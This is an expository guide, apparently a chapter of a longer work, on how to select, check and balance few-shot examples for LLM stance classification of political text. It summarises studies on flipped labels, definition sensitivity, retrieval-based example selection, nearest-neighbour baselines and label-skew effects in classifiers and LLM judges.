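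Both sets of results can be true because random labels and reversed labels are different kinds of error. With two labels, random labelling makes about half of the examples wrong. The correct and incorrect pairings then roughly cancel out, and the model relies mostly on what it learned about the task in training. Reversing every label makes the examples consistently support the opposite rule.

A toy calculation shows the difference. Suppose that $c$ examples have the correct label and $f$ have a flipped one, and that the probability $p$ of a correct answer follows

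$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w(c-f)$$

Here $b$ is the model's leaning towards the right answer before it sees any pairings, and $w$ is the weight it gives to each example. With 32 examples and $b = 2$, two invented weights give these probabilities of a correct answer:

| Weight per example | All correct | Half flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91% | 88% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 88% | 23% |

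In the first row, wrong labels hardly matter, as in most of Min and colleagues' results. In the second, flipping half of the labels lowers the score by 11 points, and flipping all of them lowers it by 76. An experiment with random labels on small models would miss most of that drop.

The same formula raises a difficulty for the minimum-wage explanation. One correct and one wrong example cancel out, which fits the results for guns and cloning. But for a model that starts at about 80% correct to lose correct labels on 32 of about 90 sentences that take a side, it would have to give each of two reversed examples a weight of about 0.8, eight times the larger weight in the table. The first few examples may well count for more than later ones, since Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples, but the explanation still requires two reversed examples to have a large effect.

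Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out written requests, is another reason for doubt. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with instruction-tuned versions of them. The tuned versions never scored below chance, even when every example label was flipped, while the untuned ones fell as low as 31%. Llama 3.3 is also tuned, but this training does not always protect a model from reversed examples, because text-davinci-002 is tuned and was still affected by them.

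### When definitions and examples disagree

More direct evidence on Llama 3.3 comes from *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which tested it and several smaller models on political texts. The three datasets contain US news reports of protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party platforms. None of the tasks is a choice between For and Against on a stated target, but the texts are much closer to contested topics than film reviews are.

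The researchers' first experiment used prompts without examples. They moved written definitions between labels, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". They wanted to see whether the model would apply the new definitions or keep using the labels in their original sense. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, a small model, averaged over ten rearrangements with 1,000 texts per dataset.

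| Dataset | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Violence reports | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party platforms | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

On a sample of 200 protest reports with one rearrangement, Llama 3.3 also kept the original label more often (57.0% of cases) than it followed the new definition (24.5%). A model that scores well with a sensible prompt may therefore be relying on what words like "rally" usually mean instead of using the definitions.

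Next, the researchers swapped two of the labels in the prompts' examples, leaving the texts and their order unchanged. The prompts had 8 to 20 examples, chosen for their similarity to the text being classified. The following table shows how often a model's answer changed from one swapped label to the other, among test texts it had given either label before the swap.

| Exchanged labels | Mistral, examples only | Mistral, with original definitions | Llama 3.3, examples only | Llama 3.3, with original definitions |
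|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and environmentalism | 45% | 26% | 71% | 9% |
| Protest and rally | 64% | 44% | 69% | 20% |
| Assassination and terrorism | 70% | 65% | 89% | 79% |

Llama 3.3 readily followed the false labels when the prompt gave it no other information to use. Instruction tuning therefore does not make it immune, which removes one objection to the minimum-wage explanation. The original definitions protected it well on welfare and environmentalism, which are hard to confuse, but did little for assassination and terrorism, which can describe the same killing. The minimum-wage prompt named the labels For and Against without defining them. Because these labels are clear opposites, good definitions might help there too, but only if the prompt also makes the target clear.

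In the third experiment, Mishra and colleagues moved the definitions of the same two labels and either left the examples as they were or relabelled them to match. They measured success with weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label and gives common labels more weight. On protest reports, Llama 3.3 scored 0.279 against the new labels when only the definitions moved and 0.597 when the examples were relabelled too. On violence reports the score rose from 0.392 to 0.793, and every other combination of model and dataset also improved. When the researchers moved all the definitions at once, Mistral scored between 0.021 and 0.025 with the old examples and between 0.485 and 0.704 with relabelled ones.

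Someone who revises a definition therefore has to revise the examples as well. Suppose a researcher decides that a bare report of a poll no longer counts as an argument, but leaves an old example in the prompt that labels such a sentence For. The example may well override the new rule. Fine-tuning does not solve the problem, since in these tests it strengthened the original labels in all six combinations of model and dataset and rarely made the models follow new definitions more often.

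Mishra and colleagues changed labels systematically, and they note that their tests do not show how a model responds to an isolated mistake. Their tests therefore resemble the reversed minimum-wage pair more than the gun or cloning cases. They also used many examples similar to the test text, which should have more influence than three fixed ones.

Newer models can be quite sensitive to plausible definitions. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 competing definitions of six concepts, including protest and terrorism, but no examples. On protest, replacing one published definition with another changed 39.5% to 47.1% of the labels, while rewording a definition without changing its rules changed 5.6% to 12.0%.

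In one case, dozens of nurses picketed a hospital at the start of a strike. All three models counted this as a protest under a 2021 definition. They excluded it under the 2024 edition, correctly explaining that the definition no longer covers strikes.

These results are compatible with the ones on rearranged definitions. A definition of protest that leaves out strikes only narrows the term, whereas defining "rally" as a march conflicts with the word's ordinary meaning. The models in this study are also much newer. For stance labels, it seems reasonable to expect a current model to apply a careful definition of "No argument", but less reasonable to expect it to accept a definition of "For" that means opposing the target.

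### Errors in the corpus labels

Examples from a well-known corpus can still have wrong labels. In a sample of about 2,000, GPT-5.2's labels differed from the corpus labels on 442 abortion sentences. In 2026, Pietroń and colleagues had one annotator label all 442 again.

The annotator considered 205 of the 442 sentences borderline, meaning that another label would also be plausible, and changed the corpus label for 90 of them. In 83 of those 90 cases, the new label matched GPT-5.2's answer. The annotator changed only six of the other 237 labels, four of them to match the model. That leaves 355 of the 442 disagreements (80.3%) as mistakes by the model.

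The team calls this a pilot and warns against drawing firm conclusions from it. It had only one annotator, who may also be wrong about some borderline sentences. It covered only sentences where the corpus and the model disagreed, so any errors they share would have gone unchecked.

The annotator changed 96 labels, about 5% of the sample, and there may be more disputable labels among the sentences on which the model and the corpus agreed. If disputable labels were spread evenly over the sample, a random set of three examples would contain at least one about 14% of the time. That is often enough to justify checking the example labels, which takes a few minutes.

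An earlier check, in the team's 2025 study, covered the minimum wage, the topic with the reversed examples. The team reviewed 31 sentences out of 200 on which GPT-4o disagreed with the corpus, and judged the corpus wrong in 13. GPT-4o had often answered "No argument", and the reviewers agreed because the sentence alone did not show which side it supported. The writer's position may have been obvious in the full text, but neither the model nor the reviewers had that text.

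### A procedure for checking examples

Most of these problems are easy to find before a prompt goes into use. The following procedure is for candidate examples, which are few enough for people to read closely.

1. Write down the target as a single claim, in the words that the prompt will use.
2. Have a reader label each candidate without seeing its existing label or any model's answer. The options are For, Against, No argument and Cannot tell.
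3. Have a second reader do the same without seeing the first reader's labels.
4. Discard any sentence that either reader marks Cannot tell, and any sentence on which the readers disagree. If they agree with each other but not with the corpus, find out why before using it.
5. Read the finished prompt once more, with every label in its place.

The target needs careful wording because a small change can alter a label. One target in the 2026 study, "The minimum wage is justified and should be increased", contains two claims, and someone may want to keep the minimum wage without raising it. Another was "Abortion should be fully accessible", which many supporters of legal abortion with a time limit would reject.

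The prompt with these longer targets performed notably badly on the corpus. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that some of the targets were narrower than the debates the human labellers had in mind, but the prompt also asked for single letters instead of words, which may have contributed. When the labels come from an existing corpus, the safest target is the one its labellers used. A researcher who wants a more specific target should relabel the examples and the test sentences.

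Readers should label the examples without seeing the existing labels, because a label can make an ambiguous sentence seem clear. Someone who sees "For" next to the complaint about fossil-fuel subsidies will probably supply the missing step to nuclear energy, and is less likely to notice that it is missing than someone who sees only the sentence.

A second reader can reduce the number of wrong labels in the prompt. Suppose each reader mislabels 10% of sentences, their mistakes are independent, and the two wrong labels are equally likely. With one reader, 27% of three-example sets would contain a mistake. Two readers would agree on the right label for 81% of sentences and on the same wrong label for 0.5%, so if only agreed sentences go into the prompt, fewer than 2% of sets would contain a mistake. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real readers tend to mislabel the same difficult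 sentences. But discarding fewer than one candidate in five matters little when a topic has hundreds to choose from.

The Cannot tell option is for sentences that depend on missing context. Mamaev and colleagues gave their models a similar option for cases such as a report that doesn't mention the crowd size when the definition requires 50 protesters. The models put between 8.6% and 63.2% of the protest texts in that category, depending on the definition and the model. In stance examples, words such as "it", "them" and "these alternatives" are a warning sign that context may be missing. The 2026 study of the corpus counted about 433 complete reversals between For and Against and found them strongly associated with sentences that begin with a word like "it" or "that".

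A sentence that depends on context is a poor example, because the model has to learn from it without the information that justified its label. It can still be a fair test sentence, since such sentences are common in real debates. The researcher can either replace the example or add the missing context. The edited sentence "Minimum-wage laws discriminate against low-skilled workers" would be a clear Against example, but the prompt should not present it as a quotation.

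The last reading is meant to catch mistakes made while assembling the prompt. Even if two readers label both minimum-wage sentences correctly, a spreadsheet error could still swap the labels afterwards. The printed cloning example also begins with a stray "Sentence:", so that word may have appeared twice in the prompt.

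## Selecting the example sentences

After checking the labels, a researcher usually has far more good sentences than a prompt can hold. The researcher can pick a few at random, or use a program to find sentences that resemble the one to be labelled, which means building a new prompt for every test sentence. Choosing similar sentences often raises the score, but sometimes their labels are almost enough to identify the right label without the language model.

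### Four methods on one sentence

Suppose the target is "stricter gun laws" and a model has to label this invented sentence:

> A waiting period gives an angry man time to cool off before he can buy a gun.

The pool below has six candidates. The sentences and both similarity scores are invented.

| Candidate | Label | Similarity in meaning | Similarity in stance | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safe-storage law keeps a loaded pistol out of a suicidal teenager's hands. | For | 0.62 | 0.91 | Storing guns |
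| Licensing would stop people with violent convictions from buying rifles. | For | 0.55 | 0.88 | Buying guns |
| A waiting period leaves a stalking victim unarmed in the week she most needs a gun. | Against | 0.90 | 0.12 | Buying guns |
| A locked safe is no use to a family when a burglar is on the stairs. | Against | 0.38 | 0.09 | Storing guns |
| The waiting period for a handgun in this state is ten days. | No argument | 0.86 | 0.35 | Buying guns |
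| The senator spoke about gun laws for two hours. | No argument | 0.41 | 0.30 | Politics |

Random selection picks three of the six by chance. In the UKP corpus, three gun-control sentences picked this way include one of each label only about 16% of the time, because more than half of the sentences are No argument. The usual remedy is to pick at random within each label. *Optimizing Social Media Annotation of HPV Vaccine Skepticism and Misinformation* (Sun, Pendyala and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on tweets about the HPV vaccine, using seven models. Picking equally from each label often gave higher scores, especially with the smaller models.

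To find the candidates nearest in meaning, a program first turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. A separate, small model computes these lists and has learned to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The program then compares the new sentence's list $u$ with each candidate's list $v$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

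The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two numbers per sentence, the new sentence might be (4, 3) and the one about the stalking victim (5, 1). Their similarity is 23/(5 × 5.10), or 0.90. With that score, the sentence about the stalking victim ranks first, followed by the ones about the ten-day wait and safe storage. It has the same subject as the new sentence but takes the opposite side.

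To find the candidates nearest in stance, the researcher must train the embedding model further on pairs of labelled arguments about the same topic. This training moves two embeddings closer together if the arguments take the same side and further apart if they take opposite sides. In the toy pool, the two For sentences now rank first. With hundreds of candidates, the third example would probably be For as well, so the prompt would contain no other label.

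The fourth method is meant to cover more of the debate, and it doesn't depend on the new sentence. A clustering program sorts the candidates into groups with similar meanings, and the researcher takes a sentence near the centre of each group. Here those might be the sentences about the stalking victim, safe storage and the senator.

### A comparison on three stance datasets

Ajjour and Wachsmuth (2025), in *Exploring LLM Priming Strategies for Few-Shot Stance Classification*, tested all four methods on three datasets. IBMSC has 2,394 arguments on 55 topics, and Perspectrum has 11,822 claims on 907 topics from a debate website. Both use only the labels "for" and "against". VAST has 15,956 comments on 5,630 topics and adds a neutral label.

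They used four models from 2023 with 7 billion weights each, and averaged every score over five runs with different random seeds. They always sorted the examples alphabetically by topic, regardless of method. The table shows macro-F1.

| Dataset and model | Random | One per cluster | Nearest in meaning | Nearest in stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBMSC, Llama 2 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.649 | 0.737 |
| IBMSC, Alpaca | 0.727 | 0.722 | 0.733 | 0.738 |
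| IBMSC, Mistral | 0.821 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.862 |
| IBMSC, Vicuna | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.747 | 0.822 |
| VAST, Llama 2 | 0.409 | 0.391 | 0.359 | 0.670 |
| VAST, Alpaca | 0.393 | 0.385 | 0.397 | 0.710 |
| VAST, Mistral | 0.566 | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.570 |
| VAST, Vicuna | 0.453 | 0.467 | 0.437 | 0.563 |
| Perspectrum, Llama 2 | 0.740 | 0.756 | 0.757 | 0.779 |
| Perspectrum, Alpaca | 0.775 | 0.780 | 0.808 | 0.770 |
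| Perspectrum, Mistral | 0.831 | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Perspectrum, Vicuna | 0.809 | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.815 |

Stance matching scored highest in eight of the 12 rows, but its advantage varied widely. On VAST, it raised Alpaca's score from 0.393 to 0.710 but Mistral's only from 0.566 to 0.570. Mistral did best with one example per cluster on all three datasets, though stance matching came within 0.005 on two of them.

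Choosing examples by similarity in meaning, the most common method, beat random choice in only half of the rows. This may be because the sentence closest in subject can argue for the other side, as in the gun pool. Mistral was the only model tested at several prompt sizes. In its prompts of two to six examples, those nearest in meaning did better than stance-matched ones, but this advantage disappeared in longer prompts.

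### Where the gain on VAST comes from

On VAST, Alpaca scored higher with stance-matched examples than with random ones, and about three quarters of the total gain came from neutral comments. F1 rose from 0.128 to 0.836 for neutral comments, from 0.538 to 0.612 for comments in favour, and from 0.542 to 0.681 for comments against.

Ajjour and Wachsmuth then looked at the comments that Alpaca labelled correctly only when it had stance-matched examples. About 91% of these comments were neutral, and 97% of the examples chosen for them were neutral too. In a prompt with 12 examples, that means 11 or 12 were neutral, so Alpaca could have labelled the comment correctly by repeating the label it had just seen.

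The selector had largely determined the label. It had no access to the test labels, but it was trained to recognise neutral comments on the training portion of VAST, which has more than 13,000 labelled comments. This is a legitimate way to classify text, but it is ordinary supervised learning with a language model as the last step.

A nearest-neighbour vote is a simple baseline for measuring how much the language model adds. It counts the labels of the retrieved examples and outputs the most common one, without using a language model. On VAST, it had a macro-F1 of 0.643, higher than Mistral or Vicuna with the same kind of examples.

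Alpaca and Llama 2 beat the vote because they were better at telling the two sides apart. Alpaca's F1 was 0.681 on comments against the target, compared with 0.505 for the vote. None of the prompted models matched the vote's 0.879 on neutral comments. The models improved on the vote by much more on IBMSC, where the vote scored 0.593 and every model with stance-matched examples scored at least 0.737.

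Ajjour and Wachsmuth balanced the labels when they chose examples by meaning or by cluster, but not when they chose them by stance, so all the examples in a prompt could have the same label. The gain from the stance method could therefore come from the stance of the examples or simply from the repeated label. Testing stance-matched examples with equal numbers per label would help separate the two explanations.

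### The nearest-neighbour vote on political texts

Besides their relabelling experiments, Mishra and colleagues compared prompts using the nearest examples from the whole pool with prompts using the nearest two from each category, and ran the vote as a baseline. They tested on party platforms, protest reports and violence reports, which are not stance data, so the results may not carry over. All the prompts below included definitions, and the scores are weighted F1 on the test texts.

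| Method | Platforms, Mistral | Platforms, Llama 3.3 | Protests, Mistral | Protests, Llama 3.3 | Violence, Mistral | Violence, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.404 | 0.485 | 0.658 | 0.652 | 0.548 | 0.704 |
| Random examples | 0.396 | 0.490 | 0.615 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.732 |
| Nearest in each category | 0.513 | 0.527 | 0.668 | 0.644 | 0.719 | 0.767 |
| Nearest overall | 0.551 | 0.570 | 0.677 | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.806 |
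| Vote, no language model | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.760 | 0.760 |

Selecting the nearest examples overall did better than selecting them category by category in five of the six columns, even though it used fewer examples. For party platforms, it used eight instead of 98. When both methods used the same number, selecting the nearest overall still did clearly better on platforms and violence reports.

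Prompts with random examples always scored lower than prompts with the nearest examples. Compared with using no examples, random examples lowered the score on protest reports, made almost no difference on platforms, and raised the score on violence reports.

On platforms, retrieving the nearest examples raised Mistral's score from 0.404 to 0.551, a gain of 0.147. The vote alone scored 0.111 higher than Mistral without examples, about 75% of that gain. Across the development and test texts for platforms and violence reports, the vote recovered between 74% and 93% of the gain. On protest reports, the gain was too small for this percentage to mean much.

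These percentages apply only to Mistral. The same calculation with Llama 3.3's test scores gives about 35% on platforms and 55% on violence reports. The larger model scored higher without examples and made better use of them, so the vote explains less of its improvement. This is some reason to expect current models to depend even less on counting labels, but none of these studies tested one.

The language model was most useful when the retrieved labels disagreed. For platform sentences in the development set whose neighbours all had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 89.2% for Llama 3.3. For the quarter of sentences where the top two labels were closest in support, Llama 3.3 was right 49.2% of the time and the vote only 28.9%.

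Any study that retrieves examples should report how accurate a simple vote among the retrieved examples' labels would be. Without that figure, a higher score could mean that the examples clarified the task, or that the search found texts with the right label and the model copied it. The difference matters when a debate changes. If a new argument against nuclear energy uses the vocabulary of older arguments in favour of nuclear energy, a system that mostly copies labels from similar examples will mislabel it, while a model that uses the sentence's meaning may label it correctly.

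A prompt without examples is an equally important baseline. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) classified news articles and YouTube videos as liberal, neutral or conservative, mostly from their titles. They chose examples that together covered the elements of each title, with equal numbers per label. For a headline about Facebook and Twitter banning a video that Trump had shared about COVID-19, the examples included titles about Trump, about both companies and about the disease.

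With eight examples, this method raised Mistral's accuracy by an average of 7 points over random choice. But Mistral had done about as well with no examples:

| Dataset | No examples | Eight random examples | Eight selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Ad Fontes news | 57% | 49% | 57% |
| AllSides news | 44% | 39% | 42% |

Careful selection mostly undid the harm from the random examples. GPT-4o benefited more, scoring 5 points higher on each dataset with 12 selected examples than with none.

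The method of selecting examples seems to matter less when a prompt contains more of them. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, compared choosing examples at random with searching for them by keyword and by embedding. The gap between the methods narrowed from about 32 examples onwards, but most stance prompts contain far fewer.

### Theme-matched tweets about abortion and guns

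An early test on contested topics matched examples to test tweets by theme. Sharma, Gupta and Bilalpur (2023), in *Argumentative Stance Prediction*, sorted training tweets into 12 clusters for gun control and 13 for abortion. For each test tweet, they drew four random examples from its cluster. Every tweet either supported or opposed the topic. The model was LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters.

| Prompt | F1, support | F1, oppose | Mean |
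|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Four arbitrary examples | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.465 |
| Four examples on the same theme | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.475 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that examples on a similar theme capture stance better than arbitrary ones. Similar examples improved results for the support label but worsened them for the oppose label, and the mean F1 rose by only 0.01. With 150 test tweets per topic, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. They also point out that always answering "support" would give a support F1 of 0.566, higher than any of the prompts achieved. That comparison is a little unfair, since always answering "support" scores zero on the oppose label and has a mean F1 of 0.283.

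The much larger gain from adding any examples at all probably came from showing the model how to format its answer. Without examples, LLaMA-2 chose a side for only about 31% of the tweets, and the other replies presumably had no usable label. With four examples of either kind, it chose a side for about 84%. These percentages follow from the mix of labels and each label's precision (the share of its predictions that are right) and recall (the share of texts deserving the label that get it). Current models seldom need examples to learn to answer with one of two words.

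Some themes were one-sided. The abortion clusters included "Abortion is murder", "Pro-life" and "Reproductive rights of women", and one gun-control cluster was about politicians who favour gun control. Four examples from one such cluster could easily share a label, in which case matching by theme becomes matching by stance. The nearest-neighbour vote would be a useful check here too.

### Borrowing examples from another topic

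A researcher who starts work on a new dispute may have labelled sentences only for an old one. In the three datasets Ajjour and Wachsmuth used, no test topic appears in the training data, so all their examples came from other topics. Even with randomly chosen examples, Mistral scored 0.821 on IBMSC and 0.831 on Perspectrum, so good results are possible with examples from other topics. It is unknown whether the examples helped, because the study did not test prompts without examples or with examples from the test topic.

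Evidence from trained classifiers suggests choosing example sentences on a topic related to the one being labelled. Reuver, Verberne and Fokkens (2024), in *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection*, return to their 2021 finding that the amount of data per topic did not predict how well a classifier handled new topics. They suspected then that how closely the topics were related mattered much more. Their work concerns topics in training data, so it is only indirect evidence about the few sentences in a prompt.

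Before running their experiments, they also predicted that a model would transfer better between topics if it had to decide whether two arguments take the same side, instead of whether one argument is for or against. A model can compare two arguments without knowing much about the dispute, but to label one "for" or "against" it has to know which arguments belong to which side. Examples borrowed from another topic don't supply that knowledge. A sentence from the nuclear debate can show that a bare fact counts as No argument, but not which side an argument about guns belongs to.

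If the examples come from other topics, each one needs its own target next to it. Ajjour and Wachsmuth's template gave the topic, argument and stance for each example, then the topic and argument of the new case. Without an example's topic, a model might treat a "For" label from the nuclear debate as support for gun control.

A researcher could use the UKP corpus to test directly whether the topic of the examples affects the labels. An LLM would label the same gun-control sentences using examples from gun control, examples from each of the other seven topics, and no examples. Repeating this with several example sets per topic would show whether labels vary more between topics than between sets on the same topic.

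### Examples written by a model

A language model can also write the examples for a new topic. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared human-written and model-written examples for classifying YouTube comments on Fox News, MSNBC and CNBC news videos as conservative, liberal or neutral. Each prompt described the video and included up to two examples per label from the same video.

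The scores on 878 human comments were close:

| Model | Macro-F1, human-written examples | Macro-F1, model-written examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Gemma's accuracy was 75% with human examples and 71% with model-written ones, a gap slightly below the threshold for significance in an unpaired test. With model-written examples, Gemma correctly labeled 44% of the liberal comments, down from 54%, and 73% of the neutral ones, up from 66%. Macro-F1 fell by only 0.03, but an estimate of how many commenters were liberal would have changed noticeably.

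GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than people, labelled the comments in this experiment, and the majority label counted as correct. The scores therefore measure how well smaller models agree with larger ones. If all three large models mislabelled the same kind of sarcasm, a small model would score higher by making the same mistake.

Tripto and colleagues based the model-written comments on human ones. They grouped real comments on each video by subject and tone, then had several language models write comments to match the groups. Someone with no human sentences on a topic would have to guess what people say about it, and the model might miss the less obvious arguments. Model-written examples also need the same label checks as any others, because a model asked for an argument against a minimum wage may not write one.

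### What each method requires

The methods differ greatly in how much labelled material they need and how much of it a person has to check.

| Method | Labelled sentences | Other requirements | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random within each label | A few per label | None | The same for all sentences, or new each time |
| One per cluster | Possibly only the chosen ones | Embeddings and a clustering program | Usually the same for all sentences |
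| Nearest in meaning | A pool of several hundred | Embeddings | New for every sentence |
| Nearest in stance | Hundreds to thousands, with both sides of each topic | A specially trained embedding model | New for every sentence |
| Written by a model | None to start with | A writing prompt and label checks | The same for all sentences, or new each time |

Clustering can require less human labelling than the other searches, because a program can group the unlabelled sentences and people then label only the representatives. If too few of these have one of the labels, the researcher can move to the next sentence in a cluster.

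Retrieval can work with a fairly small pool of examples. Haroon and colleagues normally drew from 8,000 to 20,000 labelled titles, but when they cut the pool to 500, GPT-4o's accuracy with eight examples changed by at most 3 points on each dataset. Even so, checking 500 examples takes two people days, compared with minutes for three fixed examples, and any unchecked sentence may end up in a prompt.

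Sun and colleagues left out nearest-neighbour search because it can require a lot of computation. For a few thousand tweets, that computation is small compared with the labelling. The search also gives each test sentence its own set of examples, which makes it harder to trace a strange label back to a bad example.

### When similar sentences share a side

The nearest sentences often come from one side or make the same argument in slightly different words. In the retrieval tests by Mishra and colleagues, the most common label made up between 52.5% and 75.9% of the retrieved examples on average, depending on the dataset. For about one platform sentence in six, none of the eight examples had the correct label.

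One of their platform sentences shows another way similarity can mislead. In it, the Welsh party Plaid Cymru said that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. All eight retrieved examples mentioned Plaid Cymru by name, including ones about pensioners and young people. Only one, in fourth place, had the correct label, market regulation. Mistral chose economic growth, the label of the nearest example.

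Part of the benefit of retrieval came from such shared sources. When the researchers excluded examples from the same party manifesto, Mistral's test score on platforms fell from 0.551 to 0.483. A stance study of tweets could have the same problem if its data include several posts by one person. If the final system has to label posts by people whose posts are not in the example pool, the test prompt for each post should exclude other posts by the same person.

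Selecting examples by similarity is most likely to fail on sentences that repeat an opponent's words in order to reject them. "They say waiting periods save lives, but the figures show nothing of the kind" shares most of its vocabulary with arguments for waiting periods. Its nearest neighbours may therefore all be labelled For, and a model that follows those labels will mislabel it.

Retrieving the nearest sentences separately for each label guards against this. It lowered scores on party platforms, but that task has 49 categories, so most of the examples were irrelevant to any given sentence. On protest reports, where only five labels are in use, it lowered Mistral's score by 0.009 and did not lower Llama 3.3's. A stance task with three labels is closer to the protest reports. Including equal numbers of examples for each label also prevents the model from succeeding by picking the most frequent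 label in the prompt.

Even with balanced labels, the only examples in a prompt about gun control could be three sentences about waiting periods. A further rule can skip any candidate that repeats an argument already in the prompt, so the next example might concern storage or licensing. This makes the examples more varied but somewhat less similar to the sentence being classified. In the comparison on three stance datasets, Mistral performed best with examples chosen for variety.

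## Balancing the labels and correcting a skew

A prompt with one example per label is balanced. Larger sets often have a label skew, meaning more examples of some labels than others. Random draws from the UKP corpus are mostly "No argument" sentences, and matching examples by stance can fill a prompt with a single label. A skew matters if the mix of labels in the prompt influences which label the model gives next, as it clearly did in early language models.

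### Three preferences in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, identified three biases that pushed GPT-3 towards certain labels regardless of the sentence. One was a tendency to repeat the label most frequent among the examples. This could make one example worse than none, because the model often repeated that example's label. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one.

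GPT-3 also favoured the label shown last. In a test on film reviews, the smallest version answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, even though the prompt gave three positive examples before a single negative one.

Finally, GPT-3 predicted labels more often when their names were common words. The 14 topics were equally frequent in the test data, but the model predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often the model predicted a label had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the label's name appeared on the web. These predictions came from prompts without examples, so balancing the examples would not remove this bias.

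### Label skew in newer models

Models from 2023 tolerated uneven examples much better. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) varied the balance of labels in eight-example prompts, testing Llama 2 and Mistral models on 197 two-label tasks. Performance hardly changed when six of the eight examples had the same label, and got noticeably worse only when seven or all eight did. Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to the imbalance than the others.

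*BiasICL* (2025) suggests that the bias toward frequent labels persists in models newer than the ones Reif and Schwartz used, although its task was very different from stance classification. Models that read both images and text diagnosed skin cancer and collapsed lungs from medical images. Their rate of positive diagnoses rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples.

*Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) found that balanced examples were not always best and that some imbalance may be desirable.

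Balanced examples also do not guarantee balanced answers. Reif and Schwartz measured how unevenly a model performs across labels by dividing the spread of its per-label accuracies by its overall accuracy. With eight examples, Llama 2 still averaged around 0.4 on this measure across 279 tasks. For a task with two equally common labels and 70% overall accuracy, 0.4 would mean 98% accuracy on one label and 42% on the other.

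In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash inferred students' learning styles from conversations. Both models already favoured the "sensing" style over the "intuitive" one, and adding examples increased this skew. With examples, GPT-4o correctly labelled 112 of 114 sensing learners and none of the 39 intuitive ones. On another pair of styles, the examples reversed the model's skew.

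A researcher can check for a skew without human labels by counting how often the model gives each label. If a new example set doubles the number of Against labels on the same sentences, something in the prompt is pushing the model towards Against. The counts do not show which total is closer to the truth.

### A judge with skewed examples

A skew may also have a large effect in one direction and almost none in the other. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, studied a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, received a reference answer and a generated answer to a question about a video, and decided whether to accept the generated one. Its prompt had four graded examples, some accepted (Yes) and some rejected (No).

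The main comparison used 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. The answers stayed the same when the examples changed, so any difference in verdicts came from the judge's prompt. Two people graded the same answers, and another model settled their disagreements.

| Examples in the prompt | NExT-QA, accepted | Wrongly accepted / wrongly rejected | MSVD-QA, accepted | Wrongly accepted / wrongly rejected |
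|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (set A) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (set B) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| Human verdict | 56.5% | | 63.5% | |

With three Yes examples, the judge accepted 86.0% of the NExT-QA answers, almost 30 points more than the human graders accepted. With three No examples, it accepted 58.0%, which is close to their rate.

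On NExT-QA, the judge agreed with the human verdict on 127 of 200 answers with the Yes-heavy set and 118 with balanced set A. Someone choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the Yes-heavy set, even though the judge accepted far too many answers with it. In a stance study, the same mistake could produce a badly wrong estimate of how many people support a policy.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards Yes, so Yes examples reinforced the leaning while No examples only cancelled it. The results with balanced sets do not support this very well, because the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did and about the same share on MSVD-QA. The researchers could have checked the explanation directly by recording the probabilities of Yes and No, but they did not.

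A skew can have a one-sided effect even when the totals for Yes and No don't lean either way. Suppose a skew adds the same amount to the score for Yes on every answer. It changes the verdict only on answers that were close to the boundary between Yes and No. If 60 answers lie just below the boundary and five just above it, a push towards Yes changes 60 verdicts and an equal push towards No changes five.

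The evidence for the asymmetry is thin, because the experiment had only one example set for each direction of skew. The Yes-heavy set also had a different mix of question types from the others. Ahmad and colleagues argue that question type mattered too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, but they did not test a skewed set with the same mix of question types as the others. The study tested one small judge on two labels and included no political text.

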